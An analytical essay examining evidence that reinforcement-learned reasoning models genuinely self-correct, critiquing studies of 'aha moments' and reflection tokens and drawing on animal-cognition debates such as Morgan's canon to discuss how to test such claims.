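After training, a model may revise its work more often without the revisions helping it solve more problems. To tell whether a revision helped, a researcher needs to know how the same attempt would have ended without it. Comparing answers that contain a change of approach with answers that don't is easier, but the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how hard the problems were.

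In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) made the easier comparison on more than a million answers and found that those with a change of approach were usually less accurate. They concluded that such changes are "symptoms of unstable inference behavior" and not a means of self-correction. Their data support the claim that the changes are symptoms of instability better than the claim that they are not a means of self-correction.

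### A formal definition of an aha moment

The study uses two terms. A reasoning shift is any point where the model drops one approach for another. An aha moment is a much stricter event, which belongs to a particular question q at a particular training checkpoint k. Write P for a probability at a given checkpoint, and S = 1 for an answer that contains a shift. An aha moment then has to meet three conditions:

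1. Pᵢ(right | q) < δ₁ at every earlier checkpoint i. The model kept failing this question.
2. Pᵢ(S = 1 | q) < δ₂ at every earlier checkpoint i. It also rarely changed its approach to it.
3. Pₖ(right | q, S = 1) − Pₖ(right | q) > δ₃. At checkpoint k, answers with a shift are right more often than the model's answers in general.

The researchers sampled eight answers per question at each checkpoint and by default set all three thresholds to 0.125, or one in eight. They also tried other values. On their conference poster, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro report that 0.45% to 2.80% of their smallest model's question–checkpoint pairs qualified, depending on how many earlier successes and shifts they allowed.

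Some of this rarity comes from the definition. Like Köhler's criterion of an abrupt solution, it looks for a sudden break with what came before, so a model that gradually learned to reconsider would fail the second condition. The third condition has a similar effect. If a share s of the answers contain a shift, and answers with and without one are right with probabilities a and b, then:

Pₖ(right | q, S = 1) − Pₖ(right | q) = (1 − s)(a − b)

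When every answer contains a shift, s is 1 and the difference is zero. A model that always reconsidered could therefore never count as having an aha moment, however much reconsidering improved its answers.

With only eight answers per problem, luck can also produce an apparent gain. In all five mathematics examples the paper prints, exactly one of the eight answers contained a shift, and it was also the only correct one. That counts as a gain of 87.5 points. But if one of eight answers is correct and one contains a shift, they will be the same answer an eighth of the time by chance.

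The strict detector doesn't seem to have worked as defined, either. Its third condition requires every flagged pair to include at least one right answer among at most eight with a shift, so at least 12.5% of the flagged answers should have been right. In a check on MATH-500, only 2.2% were. If the poster's counts come from the same detector, true aha moments were even rarer than it reports. The data on ordinary reasoning shifts are more useful because there are many more of them.

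### Accuracy with and without a shift

The researchers trained three models with GRPO, starting from versions already tuned to follow instructions. They tested them on MATH-500, and the smallest model also on 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 Rush Hour puzzles. (A cryptic clue hides wordplay such as an anagram behind a misleading sentence. In Rush Hour, the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to let one car out.)

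The researchers saved the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, every 50 training steps and tested 20 checkpoints at four temperatures, which gave 723,200 answers. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B added 160,000 each. The number of independent attempts is much smaller because, at two of the temperatures (0 and 0.05), a model writes nearly the same answer every time.

To find shifts, a program first searched each answer for phrases such as "wait", "instead" and "doesn't fit". OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged whether the model had really changed course. An answer counted only if it passed both tests. The last two rows below are models that the researchers tested without training them:

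| Model | Task | Answers with a shift (%) | Accuracy without a shift (%) | Accuracy with a shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.22 | 9.6 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 2.65 | 32.7 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.32 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.50 | 66.1 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 5.04 | 45.7 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4o | Mathematics | 2.51 | 65.8 | 33.8 |
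| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 4.96 | 54.3 | 20.4 |

In mathematics, shifted answers were less accurate for every model. This did not change during training, and shifts did not become more common.

GPT-4o's labels agreed well with the majority vote of human annotators (a kappa of 0.79), but the annotators agreed much less with one another (0.42). The check also used only 20 examples, which is not many given how badly another LLM judge misled Kou and colleagues. The annotators were also told to ignore small arithmetic fixes. A model that wrote "48 divided by 6 is 7. Wait, it's 8" would not count as having changed its approach, so the study provides little evidence about whether models catch such slips.

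### How Rush Hour widens the gap

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper pools the three tasks and reports that shifted answers were right 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for the others. Most of that 13.9-point gap comes from the pooling. About 83% of the shifted answers came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved whether it changed course or not.

If shifts made no difference within any task, the roughly 8,470 shifted answers in mathematics would have been right 32.7% of the time, the 1,010 in crosswords 9.6%, and the 45,800 in Rush Hour almost never. Their overall accuracy would be about 5.2%, still 11.3 points below that of the unshifted answers, so about four-fifths of the pooled gap would remain.

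On crosswords, by contrast, shifted answers were about twice as accurate. The prompt may have produced this result, which otherwise looks like the study's best evidence of useful self-correction. The prompt included worked examples, one of which was for the clue "Shoe liner at home on fish (6)". Its solution rules out a wrong reading, continues with "Re-evaluate as CHARADES" and arrives at INSOLE. The same clue was in the test set, and the model's answer to it, in almost the same words as the prompt, is one of the aha moments the paper prints.

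Shifts were so rare that a single clue could affect the result. At temperature 0, only about 72 shifted crossword answers were right, and each clue contributed 160 answers, so INSOLE alone could account for all 72. The regressions fit this explanation, since the advantage of shifted answers at temperature 0 fell from 28.2 points to 0.3 after controlling for the clue.

The shifts in this study were not entirely spontaneous, because the prompts also contained general requests to reconsider. The crossword prompt included an instruction to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" when a check failed, and the mathematics prompt included one to repeat the steps if the model spotted an error. DeepSeek had deliberately left such requests out of R1-Zero's template.

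### Shifts on attempts that were already failing

That leaves mathematics, where the gap was 18.4 points for the smallest model. Part of this gap reflects the difficulty of the problems, since it shrank to 8.3 points when d'Aliberti and Ribeiro controlled for which problem the model was answering. Separate regressions at each of the four temperatures gave 0.4, 0.3, 1.1 and 6.2 points, all below 8.3, so the size of the remaining gap is quite uncertain. For Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0, the same control reduced the gap from 45.1 points to 6.5.

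The second attempts described below also suggest that shifts tend to occur on hard problems. When Qwen2.5-7B tried the problems again, it got 67.1% right if its first answer had contained no shift, but only 25.6% if its first answer had contained one.

Even comparing answers to the same problem can't show that changing approach did harm, because a model may change approach mainly when an attempt is already going wrong. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one problem, and 50 go wrong partway through. The model changes approach in 10 of those 50, which rescues 3. It never changes approach in the other 50, which all succeed.

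Suppose a model attempts 100 problems and changes course on 10 that it would otherwise have got wrong. It solves 3 of those 10 and 50 of the other 90, so the shifts raise the total solved from 50 to 53. But answers with a shift are right only 30% of the time, compared with 56% for answers without one, so changing course appears to lower accuracy by 26 points.

The researchers did look at whether shifts help when the model is unsure. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many:

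H = −Σ p log p

In the most uncertain fifth of the mathematics answers, the raw gap was 7.4 points, compared with 22.9 in the rest. After controls, the gap in the uncertain fifth was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is no evidence that shifts help an uncertain model, and it isn't good evidence that they harm it.

These results are only weak evidence about R1-Zero. Training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 31.0% to 35.0%, Qwen2.5-7B's from 61.6% to 66.4%, and Llama's from 40.2% to 48.4%, whereas R1-Zero's score on AIME more than quadrupled. If useful reconsideration comes with large gains, these runs would not have shown it. They also limited mathematics answers to 750 tokens, which left little room to abandon one method and finish another.

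The result for DeepSeek-R1 doesn't supply the missing evidence. The model got only about 53% of MATH-500 right under the study's conditions, although Kou and colleagues measured 89.5% for a much smaller model distilled from it. The prompt, which included the 750-token limit, probably lowered its score. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often R1's answers contain shifts, with about 5% in the results table but between 0 and 0.25% in the text.

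### Asking for a second attempt

Researchers can tell a model to reconsider instead of waiting for it to change course on its own. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro collected a first answer, then asked the model again with the added cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. They see this as a sign that reconsideration can be useful when something outside the model triggers it.

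Their counts of answers that changed between the two passes make it possible to separate repairs from damage:

| Model and task | First pass (%) | Second pass (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2 | 40.6 | 23.3 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1 | 61.1 | 33.9 | 16.8 |
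| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2 | 40.0 | 21.8 | 37.1 |

If p is the first-pass accuracy, r the share of wrong answers repaired and d the share of right answers spoiled, the second pass changes accuracy by:

(1 − p)r − pd

For Qwen2.5-1.5B in mathematics, r and d are nearly equal. Its gain therefore depended on starting with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same two rates, a model that began at 70% would lose about 9 points. Qwen2.5-7B did better, repairing twice as large a share as it spoiled, while Llama lost 4.2 points overall. (The researchers ran the two larger models on only some of the answers because of the cost.)

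The paper notes that the smallest model corrected 50,574 wrong mathematics answers on its second attempt but made 23,500 right ones wrong, and argues that this can't be random flipping. That is correct, since two attempts of equal quality would produce as many corrections as new errors. The second attempt was therefore better than the first, but this doesn't show whether the request to reconsider caused the improvement.

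The study can't show whether the cue's expression of doubt improves the answer or whether any second pass would, because it reports no second pass with a neutral prompt. The researchers tried three other cues, but each implied that something was probably wrong ("this reasoning might be wrong", "this approach doesn't look correct" and "something is not right"). Comparing these cues with one another can't separate the effect of doubt from the effect of a second attempt. A second pass might help because it gives a model that ran out of tokens another chance to finish, or because the extra sentence asks for step-by-step work. A neutral opener like Kou and colleagues' "Next," would have provided the missing comparison.

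The same gap affects the claim that reconsideration helps most when the model is uncertain. In mathematics, the second pass added 15.4 points in the most uncertain fifth of first answers and 5.8 points in the rest. But the first-answer accuracy was 19.7% in the uncertain group and 35.9% in the rest, so the uncertain group had more errors to correct. An unusually bad attempt also tends to be followed by a better one, whatever the prompt. When the researchers controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, the results disagreed. In a test on 500 problems, a one-standard-deviation rise in entropy more than doubled the odds of a right second answer. In an analysis of 464,000 answers, the same rise multiplied the odds by 1.02, which was not statistically significant.

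*Illusions of reflection* (2025) had models attempt an open-ended task with definite constraints, reflect on their first attempts, and try again. The second attempts often broke the same constraint as the first, which suggests that the models had not understood their mistakes. The improvement looked largely like what extra tries would produce by chance.

### What happens after the first answer

Long-reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep reasoning, so a researcher can compare the first and final answers within each attempt. This is a better comparison than the one between shifted and unshifted answers, because the difficulty of the problem and the luck of the attempt are the same for both answers.

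*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight models, ranging from 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 attempts per model. Some of the models, including an updated DeepSeek-R1, had gone through reinforcement learning, and others had learned from a stronger model's output. A language model marked every place where an attempt arrived at a possible answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of the 426 marks they reviewed. The researchers counted everything between one possible answer and the next as a reflection.

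More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Those percentages somewhat understate the value of reflection. If a model corrects its answer once and then confirms the new one nine times, 90% of its reflections are confirmations, even though the first one fixed the answer. Confirming is also the right thing to do when the answer is already right. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time and its final answer 83%, the gain is only 3 points, but it removes 15% of the errors.

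The method also misses corrections that come before the first answer. If a model makes a mistake in the third line of a long solution, notices it in the fifth and reaches the right result, Kang and colleagues count all of it as ordinary reasoning. Their finding is about re-checking a finished answer, which may well be the least productive kind of self-correction. The models also re-checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, much as "wait" increased most on easy problems in OLMo-3 RL-Zero.

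Still, every model improved somewhat, and the comparison avoids the selection problem that affects shifted answers. For these models, reflection after a first answer helps a little but uses many extra tokens.

### Why reflective training data can help anyway

Models that write more reflection tend to be more accurate, which is puzzling if reflection seldom changes anything. To find out why, Kang and colleagues varied how much reflection models saw in training. They took long solutions that reached the right answer more than six times and made six copies of each, cut off at the first through sixth appearance of an answer. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the six versions.

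The versions with more reflection were longer, so the researchers trimmed all six to 28 million tokens. The version cut at the first answer then had 6,754 questions, and the one cut at the sixth had only 3,405.

The models trained on the most reflective version scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the least reflective one, despite seeing half as many questions. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from getting the first answer right more often and 0.3 points came from better correction afterwards.

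This was fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning does. But reflection and accuracy rose together, and the reflective text did cause the improvement, even though the models had barely become better at correcting themselves. Training curves that show both rising are therefore not enough to infer better self-correction. The researchers suspect that the longer solutions taught the models several routes to each answer. Gandhi and colleagues' primed Llama might have benefited in a similar way, though backtracking in Countdown usually happens before there is any answer to confirm.

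### Taking the reflection out

If reflection contributes to an answer, removing it should lower accuracy. Kang and colleagues tested a method that stops the reasoning once a few plausible answers have appeared and has the model give its final answer. This cut reasoning tokens by 24.5% across the five problem sets and reduced accuracy by no more than 2.9%. The loss is similar in size to the gain they had measured from reflection. However, the method leaves some reflection in place and doesn't separate useful checks from repetition.

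A finer version of this test deletes one sentence at a time from a model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Basu and Chakraborty applied it to 13 leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, in six subject areas, and describe such reasoning as "decorative" in the title of their paper, *The illusion of reasoning*. An unchanged answer is ambiguous, though, because another sentence may carry the same information. If a solution states that 48 divided by 6 is 8 and later confirms that 6 times 8 is 48, deleting either sentence leaves the answer intact. A check that finds no error will also always look decorative by this test. The test is more informative on attempts that contain an error, where removing the correction should bring the wrong answer back if the correction matters.

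Blocking words such as "wait" while the model writes would be an even cruder test. If accuracy did not change, that would show only that the word was unnecessary, because the model might open the same revision with "however". The experimenter would need to count revisions as well as correct answers, and to block an equally common neutral word for comparison.

### Evidence that the reasoning can matter

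*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures causal importance, which is how much a model's final answer depends on the reasoning it wrote. Training with rewards for correct answers lowered causal importance in some cases and raised it in others, including on hard MATH problems. The increase on hard problems makes sense because a model may be unable to solve them without written reasoning, which it doesn't need for problems it can answer directly. This result makes it more plausible that reflection helps on hard problems, but it doesn't measure the effect of reflection separately from the rest of the reasoning, most of which is ordinary calculation.

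The planted-error test on OLMo-3 gives more specific support, although it recorded only whether "wait" appeared.

Some earlier work set out to train self-correction. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first released in 2024, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues trained models to improve on their own earlier answers, and counted both the wrong answers the models corrected and the right answers they made wrong. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro accept that this shows self-correction can be trained, but say researchers still need to distinguish learning to correct from learning to sound reflective.

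R1-Zero's reward gave no extra credit for correcting a mistake, so training could raise accuracy by improving first attempts without making the model better at fixing wrong ones. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether self-correction improved. Researchers could check by giving the model the pencil test before and after training and counting how often it changes wrong answers to right ones and right answers to wrong ones, as well as how often it writes "wait".

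## Whether the simpler explanation should be presumed true

DeepSeek's reports on R1-Zero include neither a pencil test nor a coin-flip control, so several explanations of the model's reflection remain open. Many people would accept the simplest one until someone refutes it. Animal psychologists often cite Morgan's canon to defend this policy, although Morgan's own version had little to do with simplicity.

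### Morgan's canon and Ockham's razor

In 1894, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan stated the rule that researchers may not explain an animal's action by a "higher psychical faculty" if they can explain it by a lower one. Heyes (2012) recounts in *Simple minds* that Morgan put instinct at the bottom of the scale, reason at the top, and intelligence guided by associative learning between them. In associative learning, an animal learns that two events go together or that an action brings a result. A dog that opens a latched gate with its nose might understand the latch, or it might have found the movement by trial and error. If trial and error is enough to explain the behavior, Morgan's rule forbids crediting the dog with understanding.

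Ockham's razor is the advice not to assume more entities than an explanation needs. Morgan's canon concerns the kind of process an explanation assumes rather than the number of entities, and the two can conflict. Morgan thought explaining an animal's behavior in human terms was often simpler, but he wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of truth". Thomas (2019), in *Morgan's Canon*, reports that 18 of 32 history of psychology textbooks nevertheless presented the canon as a rule favoring simplicity.

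Morgan defended his canon with an evolutionary argument that philosophers have generally thought fatally flawed. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) disagree in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, although they do not set out to defend the canon itself. They read the argument as assuming that an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If both assumptions are true, a behavior that the lower faculty can produce gives no reason to think a higher one evolved.

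The assumption about advantage is doubtful for language models, because they may acquire traits that bring them no advantage. Soubki and colleagues describe "hitchhiking" traits, which spread through training without helping the model.

### Reasons for and against a presumption

The best reason for caution is that people see minds too readily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes. Almost everyone described the shapes in human terms, for example as fighting or chasing. A language model's output seems much more human than moving shapes do, because it includes sentences a person would write, such as "wait, I made a mistake."

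Mistakes of this kind also spread easily. Heyes points out that accounts of what an animal "understands" are easier to follow than accounts of associative learning, and appeal more to journalists and the editors of leading journals. Similarly, the phrase "aha moment" is easier to remember than a report that the frequency of ten words changed.

Some researchers add that lower processes are more common in nature. Associative learning occurs in every major group of vertebrates and in several invertebrates, so an animal chosen at random probably has it. This gives the associative explanation a higher prior probability.

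Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, rejects the presumption and separates two policies that people often confuse. Under the Restraining Canon, a researcher who finds a lower explanation withholds judgment about the higher one. Under the Conservative Canon, the researcher accepts the lower explanation. Someone who doubts DeepSeek's account because R1-Zero might have inherited its reflection is following the Restraining Canon. Someone who concludes from that possibility alone that reinforcement learning taught the model nothing is following the Conservative Canon.

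Probability theory shows what is wrong with the second policy. After some evidence E, the odds between a simple explanation S and a richer one R are:

P(S | E) / P(R | E) = [P(S) / P(R)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | R)]

If both explanations predict the evidence equally well, the last ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Any preference for S must therefore come from something known beforehand. Fitzpatrick accepts that prior knowledge sometimes supports the lower explanation. For instance, a fruit fly's brain is probably too small for it to think about its own thoughts. But he sees no reason to favor lower explanations in every case.

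Simplicity alone can't justify presuming an explanation true, because different measures of it, such as how few processes, evolutionary changes or how little memory an explanation assumes, often disagree. Fitzpatrick notes that an associative explanation may also need more assumptions about what the animal has experienced. Similarly, explaining a language model's reflection as inherited from pretraining removes the need for reinforcement learning to teach anything, but it may require assumptions about pretraining text that outsiders can't check. Kou and colleagues had to make such an assumption when they suggested that "wait" was latent in General-Reasoner's base model.

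Fitzpatrick and the philosopher Elliott Sober also object that underestimating an animal is as much an error as overestimating it. Fitzpatrick says that for decades many psychologists took conditioning to explain all animal behavior, without direct evidence. He also cites Karl von Frisch, who spent decades showing that honeybees tell each other where to find food. Throughout that time, von Frisch could have accepted the simpler explanation that the bees were just following the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that he would not have made the discovery if he had accepted that explanation.

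Fitzpatrick's alternative, Evidentialism, is to endorse an explanation, whether higher or lower, only when the evidence favors it over its rivals. This seems right as a rule about what to believe. It also allows earlier evidence to make the inheritance explanation more plausible from the start. Zero RL rarely introduced "wait" in the models that Kou and colleagues studied. That is a reason to suspect inheritance when a similar model writes the word, but a weaker reason for models as large as R1-Zero.

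What to do is a separate matter, because the two errors can have different costs. Suppose that wrongly crediting a model with an ability costs F, and wrongly denying it costs M. Acting as if the model has the ability has the lower expected cost when its probability is above:

F / (F + M)

A monitoring team that treats "wait" as a sign of doubt might miss serious errors if the word means nothing. If that mistake is nine times as bad as ignoring a useful signal, the team should be at least 90% sure before relying on the word. For a team checking whether a model has a dangerous ability, missing a real ability might be nine times worse than a false alarm, which would lower the threshold to 10%. The same evidence can therefore justify different precautions, but the choice of threshold doesn't change how likely it is that the ability exists.

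### Specifying both explanations

Heyes treats associative learning as a candidate explanation for any intelligent behavior in animals, but does not presume it is true. Researchers have to describe both the associative explanation and the competing one in enough detail that they predict different results.

Her example is an experiment in which Horner and colleagues let six chimpanzees choose between tokens of two colors. One color brought food for both the chooser and a partner in the next enclosure, and the other brought food only for the chooser. The chimpanzees chose the shared reward more often, but chose at random when there was no partner. Horner and colleagues took this as evidence that the animals were sensitive to their partners' needs.

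Heyes noticed that the food was banana wrapped in noisy paper. The chooser heard rustling just before she ate, so she might have come to like the sound, as Pavlov's dogs came to like a bell. A shared reward produced two bursts of rustling instead of one. The control with an empty enclosure fits this explanation too, because there was no partner to make a second burst.

The two explanations make different predictions in other situations. A chimpanzee that cares about others might be more generous to relatives or to those who have recently helped her, whereas the rustling should sound equally good from any partner. Horner and colleagues looked for such favoritism and found none, which supports the associative explanation, although their measure may have been too coarse to detect it. Heyes proposed a further test in which the chooser hears rustling from the next enclosure but can see that her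 partner has received nothing. She should keep choosing that color if she likes the sound and stop if she cares about her partner.

A comparable experiment on a language model would separate mistakes from the wording that usually accompanies them. One half-finished solution to the pencil problem could give 48 divided by 6 as "maybe 8", and another could give it as "clearly 7". A model that has learned to write "wait" after hesitant wording should interrupt the correct solution, while a model that checks the arithmetic should interrupt the wrong one. The ordinary pencil test can't distinguish these two models as well if the wrong solutions also sound less certain.

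### An explanation that fits every success

The associative explanation is harder to specify when associative learning is very powerful. *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* (Halina, 2022) illustrates the problem with an experiment on rooks, a species of crow. Each bird had to get food out of a transparent tube that contained a working trap and a harmless decoy. Seven of eight rooks learned to do this, and all seven succeeded with a second tube that had a different decoy.

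The birds might have learned to avoid a black disc that marked the trap in both tubes. The researchers therefore made two more tubes that had no useful visual cue in common. Only one rook, Guillem, solved both. The researchers tentatively suggested that he understood the causes involved.

Halina argues that associative learning could explain even Guillem's success. Some researchers believe that nearly all vertebrates can learn associations between a practically unlimited range of objects, events and actions. A rook that has handled objects all its life has had many chances to learn that solid things don't pass through each other and that unsupported things fall. The bird should learn these regularities more easily than a rule about the color of a barrier, because they are reliable and the color predicts very little. They would also help it with a tube it had never seen. On this account, the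 other six birds' failure is harder to explain than Guillem's success.

Halina recommends studying errors, biases and limits rather than continuing to try to rule out associative learning. Ruling it out would leave many possibilities besides human-like reasoning. Errors can help distinguish between them, because two processes that both solve a problem may still go wrong in different ways. Alex Taylor, who led the crow experiments with string, and his colleagues call this approach signature testing.

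A critic can likewise attribute almost any success of a language model to patterns learned from its training text, since one can always suppose that trillions of tokens included something similar enough. The model's mistakes are more informative. In OLMo-3 RL-Zero, the reflective word "wait" increased most on easy problems, where careful checking is needed least, but it also came to follow planted errors more selectively, which habit alone would not explain. Most likely, the word appears partly in response to errors and partly out of habit.

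### Failures that hide an ability

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn that critics of language models often make the opposite mistake and treat every failure as proof that an ability is missing. They distinguish competence, which is what a system can compute under ideal conditions, from performance, which is how well it does on a particular test. They describe three things that can make performance worse than competence:

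- **Extra demands in the task.** Hu and Frank tested whether models were sensitive to grammar. Asking a model which of two sentences was better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". The question also required the model to make an explicit judgment about grammar.
- **Too little computation.** A model may fail when it has to answer at once and succeed when it can write out intermediate steps.
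- **Interference inside the model.** Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The network developed a general method, but its memorized answers continued to interfere until later training removed them.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to denying that a model has an ability because it does the task differently from a person. A model that goes back and changes a wrong number has corrected itself, even if it doesn't write "wait".

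These warnings complicate claims about reinforcement learning, because underestimating the base model, for instance by using an unsuitable prompt template, means overestimating what reinforcement learning taught. An explanation that credits less to training therefore credits more to the base model, and Morgan's canon does not clearly settle which explanation to prefer.

Researchers can explain away any failure by blaming side demands, or any success by blaming the training text. A researcher who blames a side demand should be able to remove it and see the model improve. When Liu and colleagues dropped the template, for example, Qwen's score rose without any training.

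### Whether an origin debunks an ability

People often dismiss a language model's behavior by explaining how training produced it. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine arguments of this kind against the idea that such models have mental states. They find that these arguments need two premises. The first, "Competition", is that accepting the training explanation requires rejecting the explanation in terms of an ability. The second, "Better Explanation", is that the training explanation is the better of the two.

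A simpler explanation and a cognitive one can often both be true. A model that learned to predict the next token may have learned to add by doing so, because predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task. Similarly, a pupil who learned long division from a textbook can still do it.

Better Explanation can also fail, because an explanation that assumes less is preferable only if it is otherwise as good as the alternative. "It was trained to predict text" fits anything a model might write, so it gives little guidance about what the model will do next. "It can add" at least implies that the model should get other sums right.

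The same premises can be used to examine a common inference about reflection:

1. The base model already reflected before reinforcement learning.
2. If earlier training explains the reflection, reinforcement learning does not (Competition).
3. Earlier training is the better explanation (Better Explanation).
4. Therefore, reinforcement learning taught the model nothing about reflection.

Whether evidence for a simpler explanation counts against the reinforcement learning explanation depends on what needs explaining. If the question is which training stage first produced reflection, the explanations compete, because a behavior can first appear in only one stage. Evidence of reflection in the base model then refutes the claim that reinforcement learning introduced it.

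The two explanations don't compete if the issue is whether the trained model can reflect. Pretraining is also learning, so a model that acquired an ability then has it as fully as one that acquired it later. Inheritance from pretraining is an objection to DeepSeek's account of where the ability came from, not to the claim that the model has it.

Nor do they compete over what changed during reinforcement learning. The base model's existing habits can't explain by themselves why the trained version behaves differently. Mid-training may well explain where OLMo-3's "wait" came from, but something in the later training must explain why its timing improved. (It need not have been the reward for correct answers, since no one has repeated that run with random rewards.)

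Better Explanation is easier to satisfy here than in the debate about mental states, because the inheritance explanation can yield definite predictions. Kou and colleagues' version implies that zero RL should rarely make the word "wait" common in a model whose base version hardly used it. This prediction failed in only one of the 18 models they checked, though it could have failed in all of them.

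Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the origin of a model's behavior sometimes undermines that behavior as evidence of a mental capacity. A model trained on many descriptions of conscious experience can write such descriptions whether or not it has experiences, so its reports are poor evidence that it does. Similarly, if random rewards made "wait" as common as correct rewards did, that could undermine the use of reflective words as evidence that the model had learned to check its work. The model might still have learned to do so, and the pencil test could show whether it had.

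### Creating, amplifying and timing a behavior

"Reinforcement learning taught the model to reflect" can mean that the training created the behavior, made it more frequent, or made it occur at better moments. An invented example shows how these differ. Researchers give four copies of a model 100 half-finished solutions stating that 48 divided by 6 is 7, and 100 stating that it is 8. They count how often each copy goes back over the division:

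| Copy | Re-checks after "7" | Re-checks after "8" | Total | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| After training A | 60 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| After training B | 38 | 2 | 40 | 1.75 |
| After training C | 60 | 5 | 65 | 1.90 |

Training A tripled the frequency of re-checking without improving its timing. Training B greatly improved the timing without changing the frequency, so a researcher who counted only the total would conclude it had no effect. Training C increased the frequency and improved the timing. The base model already re-checked, so none of the three created the behavior.

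Creation is the hardest claim to establish because it requires showing that the base model lacked the behavior. If a behavior never appears in n independent answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Finding no reflection in 3,000 answers is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a training run that samples a million answers would contain about 1,000 examples to reinforce. A developer who claims creation needs to take a very large sample from the base model, use several prompt templates, and search for more than one wording. Even General-Reasoner's base model had written "wait" once, so the trained model's use of the word is better described as extreme amplification.

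A behavior can also be a new combination of old parts, as when Epstein's pigeons pushed a box under a banana and climbed on it. Finding the whole combination in the base model, and not just each part, would refute the claim that reinforcement learning produced it.

Claiming that reinforcement learning amplified a behavior requires comparing how often the behavior appears before and after training, on the same problems and adjusting for answer length. Evidence that the base model already reflected doesn't count against this claim, since a behavior must already exist to be amplified. To attribute the increase to rewarding correct answers, researchers also need a control trained with random rewards, with several runs of each kind.

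Testing the timing requires matched cases with and without an error, as in the pencil test. The researcher should also count how many answers the model repairs and how many it spoils, because a model that stops after every mistake but never repairs one has learned to detect errors but not to correct them.

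## Which controls a claim should report, applied to a trillion-parameter model

Several research groups have proposed testing language models the way psychologists test animals. Their advice mostly concerns what a finished model can do. Further controls are needed to find out what the model learned from reinforcement learning.

### Published proposals

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, draw five principles from research on animals:

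1. Design controls with the attitude of an opponent of the claim.
2. Vary the test materials, in case success depends on one set of them.
3. Study how the subject fails as well as how often.
4. Keep claims about behavior separate from claims about the mechanism behind it.
5. Adapt the test to the subject, so that it doesn't fail for irrelevant reasons.

A review draft of *Position* shows how much work it can take to vary the materials. Brannon and Terrace wanted to know whether macaques could judge the number of items in a picture. A monkey might instead have compared the amount of black, and when the researchers held that constant, the size of each item revealed the number. They ended up with seven sets of pictures, each designed to rule out a different shortcut.

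The draft also recommends the word "functional" for behavior whose mechanism is unknown. For example, adult meerkats give young pups injured prey to practice on, and do this less as the pups grow. Biologists can call this functional teaching without claiming that the adults know what the pups still need to learn.

The draft's own experiment tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, on transitive inference, such as concluding that A is bigger than C because A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. GPT-4o answered simple questions perfectly. Its accuracy was 97% when a prompt compared seven animals in order of size, 92% when random strings replaced the animals, and 78% when the prompt ranked the animals in the wrong order of size. In the last version, GPT-4o learned from feedback alone which word was right in each of six overlapping pairs. When it then chose between words it had never seen together,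 it got 40% right, about the same as guessing.

The draft concludes that GPT-4o has no general ability for transitive inference. The drop to 78% is decent evidence that the model's knowledge of real animals interfered with its reasoning. The 40% result is harder to interpret because "beats" isn't necessarily transitive. In a football league, B can beat C and C can beat D without B beating D. The model may not have treated the words as a ranking.

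The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes similar recommendations in her 2025 NeurIPS talk, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, and in an essay based on it, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She also urges researchers to repeat one another's experiments and publish negative results. Her example is a 2007 finding that infants prefer a puppet that helps another puppet up a hill. A second group argued in 2012 that the infants just liked seeing the climber bounce at the top. The original researchers disputed this, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

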